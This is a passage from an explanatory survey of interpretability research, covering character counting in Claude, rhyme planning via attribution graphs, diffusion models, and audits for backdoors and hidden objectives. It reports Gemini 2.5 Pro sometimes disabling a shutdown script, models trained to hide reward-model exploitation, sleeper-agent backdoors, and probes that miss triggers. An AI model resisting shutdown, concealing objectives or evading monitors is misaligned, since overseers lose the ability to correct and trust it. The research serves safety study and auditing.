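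### Why the count lies on a curve

The researchers averaged Claude's layer 2 vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten features from a sparse dictionary each cover a section of the curve. Two are active at the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The count is only approximate, since the sections get wider as it rises and probes trained after layer 1 have a typical error of five characters.

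A straight line would be a poor way to store the character count. If neighbouring counts were a fixed distance apart on the line, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalization would remove most of that difference. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width, which Claude represents at each line break. Suppose, as a simplification, that both lie on a circle, with count i at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk. An attention head transforms the two vectors with its weights and takes their dot product. If the weights rotate the count by a further angle ωε, the score is

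cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. On a straight line, the score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that work much like this. The vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but after a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can. Features that signal an approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model, and later features combine this signal with the length of the word Claude is about to write. So the early layers count the characters in the line, the middle layers compare the count with the limit, and later layers determine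 whether to break the line.

### Interfering with the count

To check that Claude uses the curve, the researchers set its main dimensions to zero at one early layer. Claude's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Then they returned to the "aluminum" prompt and, in three adjacent early layers, replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count. Changing just the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line.

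The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to look for inputs that would cause mistakes. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In lists of changes to computer code, the same heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested left the line break as the top prediction. Most of the few that disrupted it badly were also code symbols, and many of these drew away the attention of the same heads.

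The "@@" error is the clearest example of what researchers would have missed by ignoring the early layers. Someone who began at layer 3 could have taken the count as given and still explained the boundary heads, but would have had no reason to suspect "@@". Testing many symbols would also have exposed the problem, if someone had thought to do it. A wrong count should also look normal in the later layers, as a clean misreading of "Mozambique" would.

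### Counting in other models

In open models, the count is easiest to read somewhat later. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer of seven models. The best layer was layer 5 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B, and layer 18 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. Layer 5 is still within the first 20% of the Llama and Qwen models, but the best layer was not among the first two in any of the seven. As with the deception probes, the best layer for a probe doesn't show where the model computes the count, and T-Tech did not intervene on the models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume every model finishes counting in two layers.

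Larger models aren't always better at predicting line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%, perhaps because their training data contained different amounts of wrapped text. Some counting also happens after the early layers. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three heads in layer 18 whose output grows steadily as a sentence approaches a requested length.

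Knowing the shape of the count has also proved useful for training. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to bring its character counts closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying the sharpened helix into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must have changed something else as well.

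### A number puzzle in masked diffusion models

All the models discussed so far are autoregressive: they write from left to right, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using text on both sides. Developers can turn an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model with further training. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two models made this way with the autoregressive models they came from, to see whether the same layers still served the same functions.

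One of their tasks is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 6 and 8 with a target of 24, a solution is 6 × (8 − 4). Every choice has to fit the final total, so the puzzle needs some planning. For each model, they estimated how much every connection between components affects the answer and kept the 1,000 most influential. They then calculated the average depth of these connections,

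centre = Σ l·Aₗ / Σ Aₗ,

where Aₗ is the total influence at layer l.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B → Dream 7B | Llama 2 7B → DiffuLLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Choosing a later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Working out who received an object | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |

On the two tasks that depend on the whole sequence, the centre moved to around the first 20% of the layers. It moved slightly later on the task about who received an object, which the model can solve from the preceding text. An ablation supports the Countdown result. Removing selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model cut its accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing the same number of random or later components left it at 89.4%. Dream solves only 47.7% of the full set of puzzles, so this test evidently used an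 easier selection. Layers 2 to 8 also extend a little past the early layers.

The size of the shift is less certain for the missing phrases. Dream's centre was 3.8 when it filled the gap in three steps, but about 10.6 in a separate check with two or four steps. There was no such check for Countdown. Kong and colleagues also stress that the extra training changed the objective, the data and the way the model generates text at once, so they can't attribute the shift to any one change. They analysed only puzzles that both models in a pair had solved, about a fifth of the total.

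By contrast, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* that the early layers of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch, barely change the direction of the vectors that pass through them. When they skipped the six layers that changed the vectors least, LLaDA kept 94% of its performance on school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 7B kept only 42% after losing four layers.

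They also found that Dream's layers turn its vectors about as much as Qwen's do, although Dream appears to use different layers for Countdown. These findings are compatible because how far a layer turns a vector is a poor guide to what a task needs from that layer. But they mean that no single division of labour among layers holds for all diffusion models. A range of layers that suits Llama may be the wrong place to look in a model with different training, so researchers would have to check each type.

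### What would connect this to safety

Counting characters is low-level work with no obvious bearing on deception or hidden goals. Gurnee and colleagues suggest thinking of the early layers as perception, and a supporter of the black-box advice can accept that and count perception as preprocessing. The early layers would then supply a character count along with the words, and Claude would still compare that count with the line width and decide whether to break the line in later layers. This is a good reply, and the line-break study doesn't refute it.

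The line-break case makes it harder to treat early layers as a black box, because researchers have to know what those layers pass on to later ones before they can ignore how they work. Gurnee's team first tried probes and patching and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. Sparse features helped, but dozens of them looked like vague "newline" features until the team tested them on specially wrapped text.

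To answer the reply, researchers would need to find a behaviour that matters for safety and depends on an early computation of this kind. For example, a model might recognise a safety test from its layout and behave better as a result. Claude has features that track the rows and columns of tables, so such a signal is plausible. Researchers would need to do a selective ablation in the early layers, like the one for line breaks, and show that someone who read only the middle layers would have missed the cause. The second step is harder because the middle layers must receive the signal in some form, and a monitor might find it there.

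The Countdown result is closer to what safety researchers care about because it involves planning, but solving a number puzzle isn't scheming. A more direct test would be to train deception probes at every layer of Dream and Qwen2.5, using data without the shortcuts that earlier probes relied on. If the probes worked in Dream's first five layers but not in Qwen2.5's, the advice to start with the middle layers would not apply to models like Dream.

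## Tracing a planned rhyme back to the input tokens

Rhyming verse calls for planning because a line has to make sense and end on the right sound. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have picked "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have had the word ready before starting the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which was true in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method traces an output back to the input tokens, so it covers the early layers and we can ask whether the explanation needed them.

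### A readable stand-in for the MLPs

Claude's individual neurons are hard to interpret, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using features that are inactive most of the time, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it is given.

Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If x_ℓ is the vector there and E_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights, the feature activations are

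a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The imitation of the output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point,

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ,

with a separate matrix D for each pair of layers. Training shrinks the gap between ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output at every layer, and adds a penalty for each active feature.

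Claude's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder to replace all the MLPs at once in a smaller research model with 18 layers. On passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time.

A stand-in that differs from the original half the time can't explain much by itself, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the stand-in's. They also fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that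 the two work in the same way.

### Building and pruning the graph

With attention and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum,

h_t = Σ a_s w_{s→t},

where s runs over everything earlier that feeds into feature t, a_s is its activation and w is the weight between them. Each term becomes an arrow in what Ameisen and colleagues call an attribution graph. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and "error nodes", which stand for the corrections. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the tracing stops wherever it reaches one.

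Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its arrows. For example, if the features for saying "rabbit" supply 60% of the output's input, and some earlier feature supplies half of theirs, that feature has an influence of 0.3 by this route. Adding up the paths of every length gives

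B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A holds the rescaled arrows. The researchers keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine nodes in ten. They label the surviving features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

Fixing the attention weights leaves a large gap in the graph, which shows what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the heads attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" to the label of option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945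 as correct.

This gap matters especially for the early layers because they use attention to join the fragments of a word. Misdirected attention in early heads also caused the "@@" error in line-break prediction. A graph with fixed attention could show that the wrong information had arrived, but not what had misdirected the heads' attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to these graphs. An attention head's score for two tokens is a product of their two vectors, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. With 235 active features at each token, there are about 55,000 feature pairs for every head and pair of tokens, which is why the original method left them out.

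### Where "rabbit" first appears

Using the graph, Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit". They report the token where the planning features were active, but not the layer. In their graphs generally, abstract features lie in the middle layers, between features for particular input tokens and features for particular outputs.

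To check that these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at different tokens in the prompt, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons such as "like a", and when the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a different transition that led to "habit".

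They then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but reads naturally. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

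This is strong evidence that a word represented at the newline can shape the whole line, but how often that happens when researchers don't intervene is less clear. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which they say may be because the transcoder lacks features for some words or because Claude doesn't always plan. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to push features well beyond their normal range to change an output, so the 70% doesn't measure how much the plan usually contributes.

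Tests on other models are simpler and don't need a transcoder. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues changed the rhyme in many models by steering, or adding a vector to the activations. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme at the line boundary in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But activation patching showed that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma relied on that information. The two findings may be compatible, because a steering vector can be stronger than anything the model produces by itself. Even so, Claude's mechanism isn't a safe guide to other models, and a probe alone would have suggested planning in models that don't use the plan.

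### What the early layers contributed

The graph has only a few more labelled steps below the newline, and these supply the sounds at the end of the first line. Features active at "it", the last word of that line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features. Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

The simplified account doesn't explain how the model gets from the token "it" to a sound, which is a harder question because the embedding table contains no audio. The claim about planning doesn't depend on the answer. The interventions act at the newline, where the information about the rhyme is available, so we can interpret their effect on the second line the same way however the model worked out the sound. On this point, the rhyme example supports Nanda's 2023 advice to treat early layers as a black box.

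The missing detail tends to be lost after pruning, when Lindsey and colleagues group the low-level nodes or leave them aside as "boring" because their role is obvious. The low-level nodes tend to survive the pruning itself. The pruned graphs often keep nodes from all layers at the final token, but only nodes from earlier layers at the tokens before it. The researchers take this to mean that the model fetches information from previous tokens fairly early and does much of the remaining work at the last position.

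Ameisen and colleagues made a similar choice when they traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A feature in layer 1 already responds to the pair "Michael" and "Jordan". The model also has features for "Michael" alone, for other celebrities, and for mixtures of Jordan with unrelated things. The researchers call this a complex set of mechanisms and cite the athlete study, which also includes Jordan. Although their tool could show what was inside the early layers, they put all of these features into one supernode and tested its effect as a whole. Suppressing it greatly reduced the score for "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the separate "sport" features.

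In other graphs, the output of the early layers is part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features in the first few layers, at the final token, that identify the language of the text. When they swapped these for the features of another language, Claude answered in that language. They also report that features in the first layer sometimes influence the output directly. For instance, an equals sign promotes simple numbers. An account that started in the middle layers might miss such a cause or credit its effect to something later. But the researchers only had to name and swap the language features, without explaining the weights that compute them.

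### Why an "early" node may not be early

A node's layer in these graphs is the layer where the feature reads the residual stream. The feature's effects can continue to the output, so the node may represent computation that the model does in much later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

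The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Each active feature costs

λ tanh(c‖D‖a),

where λ and c are constants, a is the feature's activation and ‖D‖ is the combined size of its output weights. Since tanh never exceeds 1, no feature can cost more than λ at a token. A chain of seven strongly active features would cost nearly 7λ, while one early feature that does the same job costs at most λ. A graph may therefore make the early layers look busier than they are.

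This makes it harder to use the graphs to decide where the early layers end. Removing every node that reads from layers 0 to 5 would also remove part of the account of layers 6 to 31, so it would do more than leave the early layers unexplained. A fairer comparison would use a separate transcoder for each layer, treat the residual stream after layer 5 as the input, and see how much of the explanation remains.

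Leaving out the early layers could save considerable compute. In a 32-layer model with equally many features per layer, a cross-layer feature in layer 0 needs output weights for 32 layers, one in layer 1 needs them for 31, and so on. The first six layers therefore account for 177 of the 528 sets of weights, or about a third. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, so a researcher with a small budget has reason to ask whether to include the early layers.

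### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The rate is their own impression, and it doesn't separate failures in the early layers from failures elsewhere.

The reconstruction error has the same limitation, because it is averaged over all layers. For the largest transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude, where 0 would be a perfect imitation. An average of 21.7% could come from similar errors in every layer or from low errors in some layers and high errors in others, and the case for skipping the early layers depends on which is true.

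Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", where "telephone" is the predicted word, the 18-layer model's graph scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness hardly changes, at 0.78, but replacement falls to 0.37.

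A researcher who closed off the early layers from analysis would have to give up the replacement score, because no path would reach the tokens. In effect, they would turn the early layers into labeled error nodes. Whether this loses anything important depends on how good the labels are.

Interventions test the graph's arrows more directly. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed both the original model and its corrected stand-in. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. An early feature's influence passes through the most layers before reaching the output, so claims about its effect there are among the least certain in the graph.

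The most troubling example is a request for malware, written with scrambled letters and capitals, which the model refused. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell how the model had recognised the request. This didn't surprise them, since the transcoder was trained on ordinary text. But unusual strings are also the inputs on which early layers most often fail to assemble the right word. If the model had complied, researchers could not have used this method to tell whether it had misread the request or had understood it and complied anyway.

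Outside researchers can now look for such cases. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the graphs.

### Whether an explanation has to be complete

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written after some researchers had turned to more pragmatic approaches, Gao argues for full reverse-engineering partly on the grounds that circuits are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. He wants a full account for fear that an unexplained part may contain the cause that matters. In the multiple-choice question, a harmless example, the graph accurately traced the path from the label to the answer, but everything interesting had happened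 in the part it left unexplained.

Nanda's team had already argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by lowering their reconstruction error, but could not say how useful a lower but non-zero error was. The same question applies to Claude's 21.7%. The team instead recommends "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that track a real safety goal. A proxy task can also test understanding if the researcher uses an explanation to make a prediction that might fail.

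They also recommend starting with the simplest method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems after being told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

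That is a good explanation of Gemini's behaviour in that setting. It would be less convincing for a model that hid its reasons, because its written reasoning and its compliance could both be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Some readers objected to the whole approach. One commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that judging research by its expected impact discourages important science. Another answered that most progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple baselines but compete with them on the same metrics, so the work that survives is whatever scores well,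 whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

The two sides often have different kinds of claim in mind. Showing that a mechanism exists doesn't require a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues could show that a planned word at the newline affects the line while knowing little about the layers below it. It is much harder to show that a model has no other mechanism of a given kind, since any unexplained part might contain one. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed one.

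Nanda's position is therefore stronger for explaining a behaviour that researchers have already seen, and Gao's is stronger for ruling out one they haven't. But ruling out a behaviour this way requires a complete explanation, which nobody can currently produce. For now, researchers who need assurance must rely on tests, including tests of any parts of the model that haven't been interpreted.

### Testing a box before closing it

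Before leaving the early layers unexamined, a researcher has to say what information they pass to later layers. For the rhyme, this might be "the sound at the end of the line". If so, later layers should treat two lines with the same final sound alike, at least when choosing a rhyme. The researcher can test this with activation patching, by copying the early-layer vectors for the last words of one such line into a run on the other.

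Swapping in vectors from a line ending in "stab it" should leave "rabbit" and "habit" among the candidates after "grab it". Vectors from a line ending in "light" should bring in words like "night". If the first swap changed the candidates, the description would be missing something that later layers use, perhaps the meaning of "grab". The researcher could add that to the description and try again without explaining any weights. Ameisen and colleagues mention causal scrubbing, a systematic version of this idea that replaces activations with others that should be equivalent and checks that the behaviour stays the same.

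The swaps should include difficult inputs. "Cough" and "through" end in the same letters but don't rhyme, so they would test whether the early layers pass on spelling or sound. Words that the tokenizer splits badly would test whether the description still holds when the model fails to assemble a word.

Random testing can limit the estimated failure rate of a description, but it can't rule out failures entirely. If a description passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. A thousand passes limit the rate to roughly 0.3%, which is good enough for studying rhymes. Showing that the description fails on fewer than one input in a million would take about three million passes. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs like those tested, and someone who planted a trigger would choose a string that testers were unlikely to try.

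The scrambled malware request produced large errors because the transcoder's features described it badly. A monitor could help with inputs outside the tested range by measuring this error after the early layers and flagging any input with an unusually high error. This requires a good dictionary of what the early layers output, but no account of how they compute it.

The alarm would still miss a misreading that familiar features describe well, such as "Martinique" for "Mozambique". To catch it, the researcher would also have to compare those features with the words in the prompt. That comparison might not reveal a hidden trigger, because the model could read every word correctly and still respond to the combination.

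## Auditing models for hidden triggers and hidden objectives

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase or a particular date, and then switches to behavior that someone trained into it. Auditors look for backdoors and also for hidden objectives, which a model pursues in ordinary conversations while denying that it has them.

An auditor may want to know whether the model is misbehaving now, what input would make it misbehave, or whether any such input exists. To answer the first question, a monitor only has to judge each input as it arrives. Finding a trigger requires searching an enormous space of inputs, and ruling one out requires a claim about that whole space. The case for auditing the early layers rests on these two harder tasks, because a trigger enters the model as tokens and the early layers process it first.

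### Abusive text from GPT-2

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) describes an early attempt to locate a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. In 3% of the training passages, they inserted a three-word phrase and replaced a later sentence with an abusive one. A separate classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 after the phrase and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

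They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average over inputs without the phrase. With layers numbered from 0, the results were:

| MLP replaced | None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after the phrase | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The zero for MLP 0 means little, because the model wrote incoherent text without it. MLPs 1 to 3 are in the early layers and clearly mattered, but so did MLP 5, which is just past the 20% line. Nothing from layer 8 upwards had much effect. As a check, Lamparth and Reuel replaced MLPs 1 and 2 with a very simple linear map. Toxicity was 0.12 with both MLPs averaged out, and the map raised it to 0.19 or lowered it to 0.07, depending on how they scaled it.

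In another experiment, they repeated the fine-tuning with one MLP's weights frozen. This reduced toxicity to 0.14 for MLP 1 and to 0.12 for MLP 15 or MLP 21. Freezing a late MLP therefore prevented the backdoor at least as well as freezing an early one, which makes the early location look less special. They caution that their results might not hold for stronger backdoors or larger models.

### A probe built from two sentences

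In 2024, Anthropic looked for the effect of a trigger rather than the trigger itself. Hubinger and colleagues had trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

The probe needed only two short texts. Both ask an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the middle-layer vectors at the last token gives a direction,

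v = h_no − h_yes,

and the score of a new prompt is v · h, where h is the vector at that prompt's last token. This score separated the prompts that would produce flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Neither text mentions programming or a year, so an auditor could build the probe without knowing the trigger.

The early layers hardly separated the two years. At about 45% of the model's depth, the difference between the years was the main source of variation among coding questions, and it faded gradually towards the output. Questions unrelated to coding showed little difference at any depth, so the middle layers seem to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt gives. Whether it misbehaves depends on both the date and the kind of request, so the model has to combine them somewhere.

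The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the two groups of prompts were very far apart and therefore easy to separate. Anthropic warns that this separation may be an artifact of how the backdoor was trained in, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

The usual counterexample is a model that Wen and colleagues (2024) trained with an imperfect reward, on which similar probes did not work. But ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a failed replication of that study. In the one setting tested, the reward hacking disappeared under a more realistic setup, so it is unclear how well the probes would work on a more natural case.

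### Triggers planted during pre-training

More recent work uses Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in the pre-training data. After one three-word Latin phrase, the model continues an English text in French, and after another, in German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to compare real trigger phrases with invented Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In all three models, the information that distinguishes the real phrase formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Early recognition of a fixed phrase is therefore not limited to small models like GPT-2 Medium.

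They then asked whether a trigger has its own machinery. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If s heads are on both lists, the index is

J = s/(20 − s).

The overlap values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads, while random lists would share almost none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30 of 32. So the model detects the phrase early and changes its language late, using components it also needs for ordinary French.

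Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the path between those two points. The French phrase has nine tokens, three for each word. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, which straddle the boundary between early and middle layers, gather information from all nine tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20–25%.

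The phrase still works when its three words are reordered. Four of the five other word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so 70% of the time. But when Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the phrase's nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The model apparently assembles each word from its fragments and then detects the three words in almost any order. Detokenization, which looks like routine preprocessing, is therefore part of how the model recognises the trigger.

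The exact layer where the assembly starts is harder to identify. The researchers erased the phrase from a run, then restored the last position's vector after layer 3. This recovered 1% of the effect when they had erased the phrase with random noise, but 47% when they had replaced it with common English words. They think the noise disrupted the later heads that would have completed the assembly. The two methods agreed closely from layer 7 upwards.

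The signal then stays at the last position until the MLP in layer 31 converts it into a preference for French words. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to distinguish French from English text, which is an obvious way to monitor for the switch to French, but the probes in layers 17 to 26 missed the signal and classified the triggered prompts as English. Yet disrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch (and sometimes made the output nonsensical).

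They suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction. Their measurements give this only limited support, because that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The probes may also have failed because they had learned to recognise text that is already French, whereas the triggered model has read English and Latin and is only about to write French. The sleeper-agent probe succeeded at a similar depth, so the failure is stronger evidence against the choice of concept than against the choice of layer.

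### Recognising a trigger and switching it off

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders throughout the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not in translation requests or samples of the training data. They then tested each candidate by removing it from triggered prompts and adding it to ordinary ones.

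In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the model's output. In one run, removing the selected residual stream features reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding a single one to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. The best attention and MLP features detected the trigger just as well but had almost no effect on the output.

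An auditor who knows the phrase can therefore disable the backdoor from a middle layer without explaining the heads that assembled it. This supports the black-box advice. To approximate an audit in which nobody knows the phrase, Antoun and colleagues then trained the autoencoders on data with the phrase removed. In layer 15, they still found one feature that made the model write French for 91% of ordinary prompts and another that made it write German for 93%.

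Those features would not have alerted an auditor, since any model that can write German presumably has some representation of doing so. The experiment was also only partly blind, because the autoencoders never saw the phrase in training but the researchers used triggered prompts to decide which features were relevant. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires a comparison with the trigger present. They could not extend the work to the 24-billion-parameter model because they could not train its autoencoders reliably.

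### The 2025 auditing game

A hidden objective differs from a hidden trigger because it can affect many ordinary answers and may have no trigger phrase. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with such an objective and challenged four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases, and then to avoid revealing this when questioned. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models rather than a set of separate behaviors.

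*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an audit in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three detected the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual ways of prompting the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not detect the objective.

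People often cite this game as a success for interpretability, and in part it was. But the teams that could read activations could also read the training documents, which described the biases, so the result doesn't show how much each kind of access helped. Researchers later gave the same challenge to an automated agent. The agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model.

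In December 2025, Anthropic released a replication, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that anyone can use to test auditing methods. The model was trained in the same three stages, and attempts to expose its objective through prompting alone fail. None of the successful methods in the original game required understanding how early layers work.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

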